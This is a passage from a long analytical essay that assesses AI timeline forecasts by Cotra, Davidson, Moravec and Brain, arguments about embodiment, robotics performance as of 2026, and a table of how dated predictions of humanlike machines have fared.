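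Cotra had warned that she knew least about this input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who rebuilt six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but nobody could yet aim at transformative AI. Alexander thinks the benchmark understates progress, because the easy gains in image recognition had gone by 2012, whereas language models still had plenty of room to improve. Even without Cotra's adjustment, a halving every 16 months is an improvement of less than 70% a year.

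In an online discussion of the retrospective, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, one commenter suggested that Cotra might have felt pressure to reach a respectable date, and would have adjusted some other input if algorithmic progress had come out higher. Someone replied that she had little room to adjust that number because the AlexNet study was the only one of its kind. This overstates the case, because Cotra knew of an earlier study of six fields by Katja Grace and chose not to examine it in detail. But she relied on a second-hand summary of Grace's results, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, and even the fastest of these is much slower than the rate Alexander reports. The available evidence is enough to explain the error without any pressure.

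Cotra's model also spread its probabilities too narrowly, giving less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed values when both were uncertain and could change over time. Entering a range for algorithmic progress would have given early dates more weight and made the importance of that input easier to see.

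### Where the 10.7 and the 3.6 come from

Alexander uses the number 3.6 for two different quantities. One is the yearly growth in physical computing that he reports from Epoch AI's data, and 3.6 times 3 gives roughly 10.7. The other is the total growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. This may be a slip or a coincidence. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs contribute 1.4-fold growth a year. Someone who missed that but otherwise predicted physical computing correctly would have expected growth of about 2.6-fold. With algorithms improving by 30% a year, the total comes to 3.3, which is close to 3.6.

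Alexander took the comparison from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, whose main figures were different. Crox put the growth of physical computing at four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic improvement at threefold, for a combined rate of about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. The table shows how long each rate would take to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, Alexander's rough figure for the distance Cotra's model had to cover. It assumes steady growth from 2020, though none of these models assumes that.

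| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10^12-fold | Date reached | Delay if the requirement is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Davidson's model, according to Crox) | 30 | 2050 | 7.5 years |
| 3.6-fold (Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 | 5.4 years |
| 10.7-fold (actual, according to Alexander) | 12 | 2032 | 2.9 years |
| 12-fold (actual, according to Crox) | 11 | 2031 | 2.8 years |

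The lower rate fits Cotra's median better, but the conclusion is almost the same with either pair of numbers. Actual growth was several times the expected growth, and correcting for this brings the date forward by about ten to twenty years.

The uncertainty about algorithms matters more. Epoch AI estimates threefold progress a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold, which would put Alexander's total between 7 and 22. Hardware and software progress are also hard to separate. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, engineers have to work hard to keep ever faster chips busy. If a company moves to faster chips and uses the same percentage of their peak speed as it did a year ago, an outsider will record growth in computing and no algorithmic progress, even though the growth depended on new software.

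Alexander reports that Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030 instead of Davidson's 2043. In Crox's analysis, faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computing requirement 5,000-fold, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, based on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research. Together the two changes gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for slower growth and other scenarios.

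Crox derived the lower requirement from what existing AI systems could do, not from a brain estimate. He used Davidson's assumption that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them takes a million times more effective compute. Brains play only a small part in that assumption, as animal brain sizes were one of seven considerations behind it. The successor model gives 2030 partly because Crox replaced the biological anchor.

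### Computing as a driver and the brain as a yardstick

Computing has been a better guide to AI progress than McCarthy's comments suggested. Larger networks trained on more data have gained new abilities fairly predictably, and Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing this in 2020. He also thinks that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. That is debatable, because since 2024 developers have improved their systems by letting them calculate for longer before they answer. This takes more computing to run the system, which Cotra's model did not track, but no larger training run. It is still a way to get better results from more computing.

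Moravec and Brain, however, needed a narrower premise, that intelligence would follow from cheaper hardware. Davidson's breakdown of effective compute, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has three factors: software, operations per dollar, and dollars spent. Epoch AI estimates that operations per dollar grow 1.35-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is only about an eighth of the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute. Better algorithms account for nearly half, and companies' higher spending on bigger and longer training runs accounts for the rest. At that rate, cheaper chips alone would have increased effective compute about sixfold between 2020 and 2026, instead of more than a millionfold.

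So software improved through people's expensive work, not automatically once the hardware existed. Part of that work was using the hardware for experiments, as Shulman said. The long gap between the supercomputers of 2004 and capable AI systems fits this account better than the idea that enough processing power makes programming easy.

The case for using the brain in forecasting is much weaker. Alexander argues that the most plausible of Cotra's anchors, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, still looks about right. He also argues that using it alone would barely have changed her result. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, which rules out the shortest horizon. But nobody can confirm the anchor until AGI exists. Alexander can only compare forecasts with each other, and he admits that the anchors' apparent success may be luck.

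An early arrival wouldn't confirm it either, because AGI in 2030 would be compatible with almost any published brain estimate. At recent growth rates, a requirement 1,000 times higher delays the forecast date by less than three years. The brain estimate will matter more if growth slows. Crox expected money to become a serious constraint around 2030, when the next generation of training runs would require data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars each.

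The step from the brain to a neural network is the weakest part of the model. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph noted that Cotra took machine learning to be roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this largely on how other machines compare with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, despite enormous improvements in algorithms between those years. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully here, because this step depends on how machines turn computing into intelligence, and comparisons with kidneys and leaves don't show that.

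Moravec's yardstick can also be checked on animals much simpler than people. He rated a housefly, which has 100,000 neurons, at 100 MIPS, and AI researchers' computers had passed that speed by 1998. Yudkowsky made a similar check with spiders in the part of his dialogue set in 1988. He argued that if enough hardware made the rest easy, the supercomputers of that time should have matched spiders' agility and vision better than they did.

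## What a robot body adds, and what today's robots show

Unlike spiders, the supercomputers of 1988 could not move, and some researchers thought this difference mattered more than processing speed. Embodiment means having a body with sensors and limbs through which a system perceives and acts. People have made three claims about why it matters. The strongest is that nothing can be intelligent without a body. A weaker claim is that a body gives a machine experience that it can learn from and could hardly get any other way. The weakest is that a machine needs a body to do physical work, however it became intelligent.

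Moravec's and Brain's forecasts depend only on the claim that physical work requires a body. That claim is hard to dispute, since a robot that cleans bathrooms needs a way to hold a brush. If intelligence itself required a body, engineers would have to build capable robots before they could expect machines to reason.

### The case that intelligence needs a body

AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s mostly worked on symbols. A program solving the classic monkey-and-bananas puzzle, for example, received a list of facts about boxes, bananas and which objects were above others, so it didn't have to find the objects itself. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called this approach fundamentally flawed. His "physical grounding hypothesis" holds that an intelligent system must connect its internal representations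 to the physical world through sensors and motors. Because "the world is its own best model," as Brooks put it, such a system can look again at its surroundings and has little need for a stored description of them.

Brooks built robots on this principle. The first, Allen, had three layers of control. One kept it away from obstacles, another sent it in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the third steered it towards distant places. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that could chase moving objects without hitting them, each ran a similar program on a single chip with 256 logic gates. A housefly does far more than a toy car, but the cars suggest that simple robots of the time lacked good designs at least as much as computing power.

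Brooks also argued from the timing of evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple to add once a creature can move, sense its surroundings and stay alive. He acknowledged that the same dates could support the opposite view, that symbols may have been the great invention because progress was so quick after them, and that AI researchers can therefore skip the earlier stages. He rejected this view because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That is a good reason to design mobile robots his way, but a program that never moves may not have the same trouble.

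In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a separate argument about meaning. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown characters, and the learner never reaches anything they stand for. Code-breakers can decipher dead languages, but only because they already know another language and the world it describes. Harnad concluded that the symbols in a computer, like the words in a book, have meaning only for the people who read them. He proposed tying the basic symbols to the senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes by sight can then learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes. This requires eyes more than limbs, so training on photographs might provide some of that connection.

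The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people handle everyday situations through bodily skill, which no list of rules can capture. In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein described a planned robot that would apply ideas of this kind. It would have sight, hearing and skilled hands, and would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience, moving to more abstract tasks over time.

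The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He thought mobile robots forced researchers to spend their time on the mechanics of perception and movement. A program can act in a real environment made of software, such as an operating system or a database, where experiments cost much less. The AI agents of 2026, which write and test software for hours at a time, work in this kind of environment.

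### Theorems from machines without bodies

OpenAI's 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes problem is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence needs a body. The system that worked out how fluids can behave had no sensors or motors.

One reply, which follows naturally from Harnad's comparison with a book, is that the system did depend on bodies other than its own. It learned from text by people who had poured water, stirred tea and drawn diagrams of waves, and so drew on their experience. This is probably true, but it gives up most of the original claim and keeps only the historical point that people with bodies had to write the text. If a machine can learn what it needs from human writing, forecasters have no reason to wait for good robots before they expect machines that reason.

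Harnad could still maintain that the proof means nothing to the system that produced it. But he also made a claim about performance, suggesting that symbolic programs might have achieved so little because they lacked grounding. Part of his remedy was neural networks connected to senses. Language models are neural networks, and those trained mainly on text have gone well past the limits he had in mind.

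Mathematics is the most favourable case for a machine without a body, because a computer can check a proof without using the meanings of its symbols. Ordinary language is a harder test, yet even Brooks acknowledged in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that language models became proficient with none of the real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need. He included himself among the researchers who were astonished.

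Wladawsky-Berger (2026) still concludes from Brooks's early work that intelligence based only on symbols and text may be incomplete. This seems right for physical skill. The language models that steered a simulated humanoid in November 2026 could presumably have explained how to load a washing machine, but none managed to load one. As a claim about reasoning, however, the idea has much less support than it had in 1990.

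### Experience that nobody writes down

The claim that a body supplies useful data has held up better. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control robots, explains why in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). People don't post instructions on how to move an arm while cleaning a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. Written advice helps a violin pupil only a little because those movements are also hard to put into words.

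To test how much robot experience matters, the company gave two models further training on a set of household tasks. π0.6 had already learned from a large and varied collection of robot data, while the other, an ordinary model, had learned from pictures and text. π0.6 succeeded 52% of the time and on average got 72% of the way through a task. The ordinary model never succeeded and on average got 9% of the way.

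This is strong evidence that machines learn to handle objects by handling them, but not that the same experience would make them better at algebra or planning a business. Moravec expected some such benefit because he thought knowledge of the physical world would improve a program's reasoning, but the theorem-proving systems have worked without that knowledge.

### Moravec's paradox and the rising water

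Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning tasks hard for people are easier for machines than seeing, moving and handling things. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec traced it to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students. The best robot programs did much worse than a six-month-old child, taking hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failing.

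Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Human ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly without noticing, because until recently they had no competition. He thought that a few hundred neurons, rewired for arithmetic, could do a sum in milliseconds that takes a person minutes.

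In his 1998 paper, Moravec illustrated this with a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Computer performance is like water slowly flooding this landscape. It began to cover the lowlands around the middle of the 20th century and had reached the foothills by 1998.

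Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data. Programmers can't write down skills they aren't conscious of, and machines can learn such skills only where someone has recorded enough examples. The company sells models that learn from data, so it has a reason to favour this explanation, but the explanation fits the history of computer vision better than Moravec's does. Sight is one of the oldest skills animals have, so by his reasoning it should have been among the last that machines acquired. Yet neural networks have been the dominant method for labelling images since 2012. They learned from pictures that people had already labelled, and nobody had a comparable record of how people use their hands.

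Moravec was broadly right about the order in which machines would match human abilities. They have proved major theorems, but they still can't match people at handling everyday objects. Theorem proving was harder than he thought, though. He already counted it as threatened in 1998, and it took another 28 years for an AI system to solve a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes.

Progress has also been uneven across the abilities at the peaks. Chatbots can hold a conversation on almost any subject, which covers a good part of social interaction, and driverless cars carry paying passengers. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI (2026) explain why moving about has turned out easier than handling things. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Moving about also involves fewer contact forces, so training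 in simulation carries over to reality more reliably. Walking on legs remains a partial exception. Fortune (2025) reported that speakers at a conference that December warned that many humanoids able to do backflips still struggled with stairs.

### Reasoning first, hands later

Moravec's plan for robots puts the same skills in the opposite order. He predicted dates for four generations, each with a computer on the scale of a more capable animal's brain. Reasoning comes last, in a robot that can already see, handle things and learn.

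| Generation | Computing power in MIPS (1999 version) | New ability | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, from a fixed program | A few chores only |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learns from success and failure | In use, for particular tasks |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearses tasks in a simulation | In use, mostly for training before the robot starts work |
| Human | 100 million | Reasons about the world | Superhuman at some mathematics, but not in robots |

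The plan and the landscape conflict less than they seem to. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected the AI industry to keep improving its reasoning programs separately until they far exceeded human ability. Robots would get these programs last because the programs needed a tidy description of the world, with facts such as whether a knife was on the countertop. Only a robot that could recognise objects and simulate what they do could supply that description.

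He also expected programs without bodies to get their understanding of the physical world from simulators that robots had tuned through experience. In his example, a robot hears that the water is running in the bathtub, adds the water to its simulation, predicts that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap.

Robotics has borrowed more from language and image models than those models have borrowed from robotics. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind all build their robot models on top of models first trained on pictures and text. Figure also connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots track their progress through a task. A machine can now work out from text that a bath will overflow, but it may still lack the physical skill to turn the tap.

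Events therefore fit the landscape much better than the four generations. Robots were learning by trial and error and rehearsing in simulation before any of them could do most simple chores. Moravec's belief that robotics would be the fastest route to thinking machines has proved even less accurate. He wrote in 1993 that the AI industry had imitated only about a millionth of the problem, yet programs from that industry now do most of the reasoning for robots.

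### Computers built for humanoids

A robot that balances on two legs can't wait for a distant data centre to respond, so it has to do some of its computing on board. Jetson Thor, a module 10 centimetres long and just under 9 wide, is one of the fastest computers built for this purpose. In its January 2026 specification, NVIDIA rates it at 2,070 trillion FLOP/s, with 128 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 40 to 130 watts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

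The headline speed is for 4-bit arithmetic and includes operations on zeros that the chip skips. The module's 2,560 graphics cores run at up to 1.57 billion cycles per second. If each core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, together they do about 8 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which is less than a PlayStation 5 can do.

| What counts as an operation | Jetson Thor, per second | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Carlsmith's 10^15 |
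|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic, with skipped zeros | 2.1 × 10^15 | 21 times as much | Twice as much |
| 4-bit arithmetic, without them | 1.0 × 10^15 | 10 times as much | About equal |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 8 × 10^12 | A twelfth | Less than a hundredth |
| Instructions on the graphics cores | 4 × 10^12 | A twenty-fifth | Different unit |

Whether a humanoid can already carry a brain's worth of computing therefore depends on the choice of operation, since the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 500. A larger NVIDIA system for robots and medical machines, with an added graphics card, reaches 5,581 trillion FLOP/s on the headline measure, which changes every comparison by less than a factor of three.

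These choices matter much less in a comparison with Moravec's simplest robots. Even on the lowest count, Jetson Thor performs about 4 million MIPS, close to the 5 million he gave his monkey-like robots and 800 times the 5,000 he gave the lizard-like ones. Moravec thought 5,000 MIPS would be enough for chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. Robots already vacuum floors and deliver packages. But according to Rivière and Denain, no robot had shown by February 2026 that it could lift a rubbish bag out of an indoor bin, close it and carry it outside. Tesla's Optimus had dropped a bag into an outdoor bin. A one-armed wheeled robot from Loki Robotics had taken a bag out of a building by lift, about ten times more slowly than a person would, but couldn't tie it.

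This is a better test of the hardware argument than any comparison with a human brain, because Moravec named both the chore and the computing power, and the power now available far exceeds his figure. He said that gaps of this sort would count against him. He also said explicitly that the mechanical body was not the obstacle, which weakens the defense that robots lack a good hand rather than computing power.

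### How robots perform in tests

Videos of robots are hard to learn from because a company can film a hundred attempts and show only the best one. The most useful recent test came from the roboticist Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI and had no product to advertise in it. In September 2025 he set 15 challenges for humanoid robots and demonstrated them himself in a silver bodysuit. They included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange.

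Holson expected the tasks to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reported that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months. The company collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks and used a robot with grippers, not a humanoid with hands. The 52% average success rate, which is too low for a household robot, comes from this test. Physical Intelligence did not publish the number of attempts and said that its robots were often inconsistent. It also did not show its robot opening any lock it had not practised on.

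Other tests, collected by Rivière and Denain, show much higher success on narrower work.

| Robot | Task | Amount of testing | Success | New places or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | Holson's challenges | Not published | 52% on average | Not shown for locks |
| Figure's humanoid | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | One hour, uncut | About 95% | Not shown |
| DYNA Robotics | Folding napkins | Over 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% | One kind of item |
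| DYNA Robotics | Folding towels for ten businesses | Over 200,000 in three months | 99% accepted | Uniform items |

The napkin robot worked for a day and a night without help, folding one napkin about every 100 seconds. The company put this at 60% of human speed, which implies that a person took about a minute per napkin. Either the fold was elaborate or the person worked slowly. The towel figures are more impressive because customers were paying, though about 2,000 of the 200,000 towels (1%) had to be folded again.

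Success drops when the objects vary. Physical Intelligence reported a 95% success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. Its robots have also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home they had never seen. An earlier model, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy bedrooms in new homes nearly as well as a model trained in those rooms, although it often needed more than one try. Rivière and Denain treat such tests as exceptions, since most demonstrations show a robot doing a task where it practised, and they warn against assuming that it could do the same elsewhere.

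Training on many tasks seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models trained on a single task each, in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. After some extra training on each task, the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task.

### Where robots have jobs

Driverless cars are the most successful robots that work among the public. Waymo's give more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By that measure, they outperform humans at a physical task on the roads they serve. But in November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove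 into a section closed for construction, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country.

Brooks noted in 2025 that staff remotely monitored cars with nobody in the driver's seat and occasionally sent them instructions. He made an exception for Tesla's robotaxis, which had a safety operator in the front passenger seat. Waymo's safety record is therefore partly due to its human support team, although monitoring the cars remotely is not the same as driving them.

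Companies use robots to handle objects mainly where they can arrange the workplace around them. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots, most with limited autonomy. Its Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed and alerts a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time, perhaps 99.9%. Unlike the humanoid in Brain's restaurant, Vulcan is a fixed arm in an area that people don't enter.

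Humanoid robots have done little paid work. The clearest case in Rivière and Denain's survey is the Chinese battery maker CATL, which uses them to plug connectors into battery packs, a difficult task because the cables bend and sag. CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed. Figure's package sorter was not yet in real use in February 2026, when the survey appeared, and was about four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain found that a human shape is rarely the best one for industrial work.

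Remote operation makes some of the other evidence hard to judge. The humanoid Neo, which the company 1X sells for $20,000, has watered plants on video, but a person was apparently controlling it. Loki Robotics ran its wheeled cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but acknowledged that people had to take over by remote control in many unusual cases. What a robot does under remote control is evidence that its body is good enough, but not that a machine has the intelligence to do the same work.

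### Brooks on learning from video

Brooks's 2025 essay is the most detailed case against the current generation of humanoids. Figure and Tesla want a single robot that can do any manual job without changes to the workplace, so it has to be about as good with its hands as a person. Both companies planned to train their robots on video of people doing chores. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts. Brooks acknowledges that he has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. Investors had asked him why he bothered, because they expected humanoids to do most jobs in two years.

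He argues that in machine learning's great successes, with speech, images and text, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the task. Speech programs receive sound already divided into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks copy part of the structure of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text, which people had long ago invented to carry language across distance and time. Touch has no such history, and nobody has a good way to record it, store it or play it back. Cameras don't capture it.

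Brooks illustrated the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long, though she could still see and could feel the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

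One reader replied that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds down a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He added that people often find things by feel in a bag they can't see into. That seems a fair answer, since the companies promise robots that can do any manual job. Another reader raised a harder objection. Sceptics used to say that a program could never master language from text alone, because text lacks the experience behind the words, and they were wrong. Brooks had conceded as much about language in the same essay. But the analogy is imperfect, as this reader also saw, because the web held an enormous amount of text before anyone built a language model, and there is no comparable store of data on handling objects.

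The developers' best answer to Brooks is Physical Intelligence's result on Holson's challenges, which came three months after his essay. Holson had chosen those tasks because they were hard for robots, and Brooks had recommended them to his readers. But Physical Intelligence collected new data for each task and did not rely only on video of people. Brooks had told a commenter that he was criticizing the idea of learning purely from ordinary cameras, as Tesla and Figure proposed. The result therefore doesn't refute his narrow claim, though it seems to weaken the case for his general pessimism.

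Physical Intelligence also reported in December 2025 that robot models start to benefit from human video as they grow larger. If that continues, video could help a robot that has already learned the basics with its own arms, much as it helps a person. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* noted that Figure released footage of impressive dexterity just after Physical Intelligence's success. As Brooks had warned, a robot hand that does one task well on film may be unable to do another.

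### What else holds robots back

Laundry came first because it suits the way robots learn, as Holson describes it. Typically a person guides the robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a network learns to imitate the recordings. The operator usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists or do much with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and Holson estimated the precision at 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough for folding a towel. Holson explained in IEEE Spectrum that peeling an orange takes more, because the fingertips have to push hard and precisely at the same time.

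To make better recordings, Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and has touch sensors, so the system records touch as well as movement. It still doesn't record most of what a person senses through the arm and skin.

Robot hands are themselves a limitation. Brooks reports that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, as it was in the 1970s. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and its robot needed a tool to peel the orange. Moravec was wrong that bodies were already adequate for those two tasks, though he may have been right about most of the others. If people guided the robot through those other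 tasks to collect the data, as is usual, then the gripper was capable of doing them, and the failures came from the program or from what the robot could sense.

More processing power doesn't necessarily make a robot quicker to respond. A network that uses all its parameters at every step has to read them from memory each time. Jetson Thor's memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, so a network that filled all 128 gigabytes could take only about two steps per second. To take 100 steps per second, it would have to fit into less than 3 gigabytes. This is one reason to split a humanoid's work into layers. NVIDIA describes fast control at the bottom and slower reasoning at the top, where a delay does less harm. A robot can therefore plan with a sophisticated program and control its fingers with a much simpler one.

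Robots can partly make up for their slowness by working longer hours. They typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task, according to Rivière and Denain, but can work 20 hours a day. That equals nearly seven hours of human work at a third of human speed, or two hours at a tenth. Battery life is a bigger problem, since the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a charge.

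Full-sized humanoids are also dangerous when they fall. Powerful motors keep them upright by correcting every wobble, and in a fall the legs can swing with great force. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape has about eight times the mass, so its limbs hit with about eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a walking one, which would rule out most care work and work in most kitchens.

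Reliability may be the hardest of these problems, because errors multiply. If a robot can't recover from mistakes and succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it finishes a ten-step chore only 60% of the time. Even at 99% per step, it fails one time in ten. Robots that notice and correct their errors do better, as Figure's package sorter did. But Moravec found in the 1990s that customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down stairs, and he set the commercial standard at six months without a serious problem. A robot that did one ten-step chore a day would need to succeed at about 99.96% of its steps to have an even chance of meeting that standard.

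## How the dated predictions have fared

Moravec wanted robots that could work for six months without a serious problem, and in 1999 he thought they were less than a decade away. That date has passed, and so have many of the dates Brain gave in 2003. The table shows how their forecasts had fared as of December 2026, along with a few by other people who expected humanlike machines soon. Forecasters often hedge with "could" or "perhaps". A forecast hedged this way could never be wrong, so each one is judged here as a firm prediction for its date.

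| Forecast | Made by | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | Simon, 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Missed |
| Machines can do any work a person can | Simon, 1965 | 1985 | They still can't | Missed |
| Human-equivalent computing, given an Apollo-scale effort | Moravec, 1974 | About 1984 | Nobody made the effort | Void |
| Human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade" | Moravec, 1978 | 1980s | Nothing close | Missed |
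| Robots with the brainpower of a cat | Warwick, 1997 | 2002 | None | Missed |
| Mobile robots that work reliably in unfamiliar buildings | Moravec, 1999 | 2009 | Some in industry, far fewer than he expected | Partly met |
| Person-sized robots that do simple chores | Moravec, 1999 | 2010 | Only small vacuum cleaners | Missed |
| Flawless speech recognition on the telephone | Brain, 2003 | 2013 | Better, but not flawless | Missed |
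| Automated checkouts at every big-box retailer | Brain, 2003 | 2015 | At most of them | Partly met |
| Shelf-stocking robots in big stores | Brain, 2003 | 2015 | People still stock the shelves | Missed |
| Airlines start to replace their pilots | Brain, 2003 | 2015 | None has | Missed |
| Five million US retail jobs lost to automation | Brain, 2003 | 2016 | Retail employment rose slightly | Missed |
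| Robots with roughly human senses and dexterity reach the market | Brain, 2003 | 2025 | Humanoids on sale, but much clumsier than people | Missed |
| Computers match people wherever people are still better | Kurzweil, 2017 | 2029 | | Not yet due |
| A $10,000 humanoid replaces three cleaners | Brain, 2003 | 2030 | | Not yet due |
| First fully robotic fast-food restaurant | Brain, 2003 | 2031 | | Not yet due |
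| A freely moving machine with human intellect | Moravec, 1999 | 2040 | | Not yet due |
| Robots more intelligent than people | Warwick, 1997 | 2007 to 2047 | | Not yet due |

Twelve of these forecasts have reached their target dates, excluding the void one. Two came partly true and ten missed. The ten that missed all predicted the machine too early, although Moravec and Brain were much better at predicting the speed of computers.

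### Moravec's moving date

In 2004, Moravec published a frank history of his own predictions. Thirty years earlier, he had thought that an Apollo-scale effort could produce a computer as powerful as a brain in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Intel had just put a whole computer on one chip, and he imagined connecting a million such chips, with researchers developing the algorithms on the machine as it grew.

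By the end of the 1970s it was clear that no such programme was coming. He then thought that a powerful enough supercomputer could be built in about 20 years with as much effort as went into the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he instead worked out when ordinary buyers would be able to afford the hardware.

| Year of forecast | Expected date | Years ahead | What he expected |
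|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | About 1984 | 10 | Enough computing power, for a few billion dollars |
| About 1979 | About 2000 | 20 | Enough computing power in a supercomputer |
| 1988 | 2030 | 42 | Enough computing power in a personal computer |
| 1995 | 2040 | 45 | Robots as smart as people |
| 1999 | 2040 | 41 | A freely moving machine with human intellect |

The 1995 date comes from a Wired profile that Elon University keeps in a database of predictions. The subheading of the 1999 article gives 2050, but magazine editors usually write subheadings.

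Between 1974 and 1999, the expected date moved by 56 years, or 2.2 years for every year that passed. Most of that movement came by 1988, including 30 years between about 1979 and 1988. The date moved another ten years by 1995 and was the same in 1999.

These figures overstate the delay, because what he was predicting changed too. The first three forecasts are about computing power, at a lower price each time, and the last two are about a finished robot. The ten years between 2030 and 2040 can therefore be read as time to build and program the robot once the hardware exists.

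It is fairer to compare the forecasts at a fixed price. In his 1976 essay on intelligent machines, Moravec expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent computing in about 1986, and he wrote that electronics usually became ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, $1,000 would have bought the same power in 2001. By 1988 he expected $1,000 to buy it in 2030. The forecast date for that price therefore moved 29 years later, and it has stayed at 2030 since.

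The early date was wrong partly because he started from too low a price. He based the price of his $1,000 computer of 1976 on parts bought in bulk, but by his own later figures, a machine as fast as a PDP-10 did not sell for $1,000 until 1990. In the mid-1980s, a million dollars' worth of workstations provided about 100 MIPS in total, a ten-thousandth of what he had thought a brain required.

In the 2004 account, Moravec explained the changes in his forecasts by how much computing a brain needs and how much researchers could afford. He did not say that programming had turned out harder than he expected. By then, supercomputers had passed his 1988 estimate of the computing a brain needs, but no humanlike program had followed. He said this was because robotics researchers could not get time on those machines.

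### The household robots of 2010

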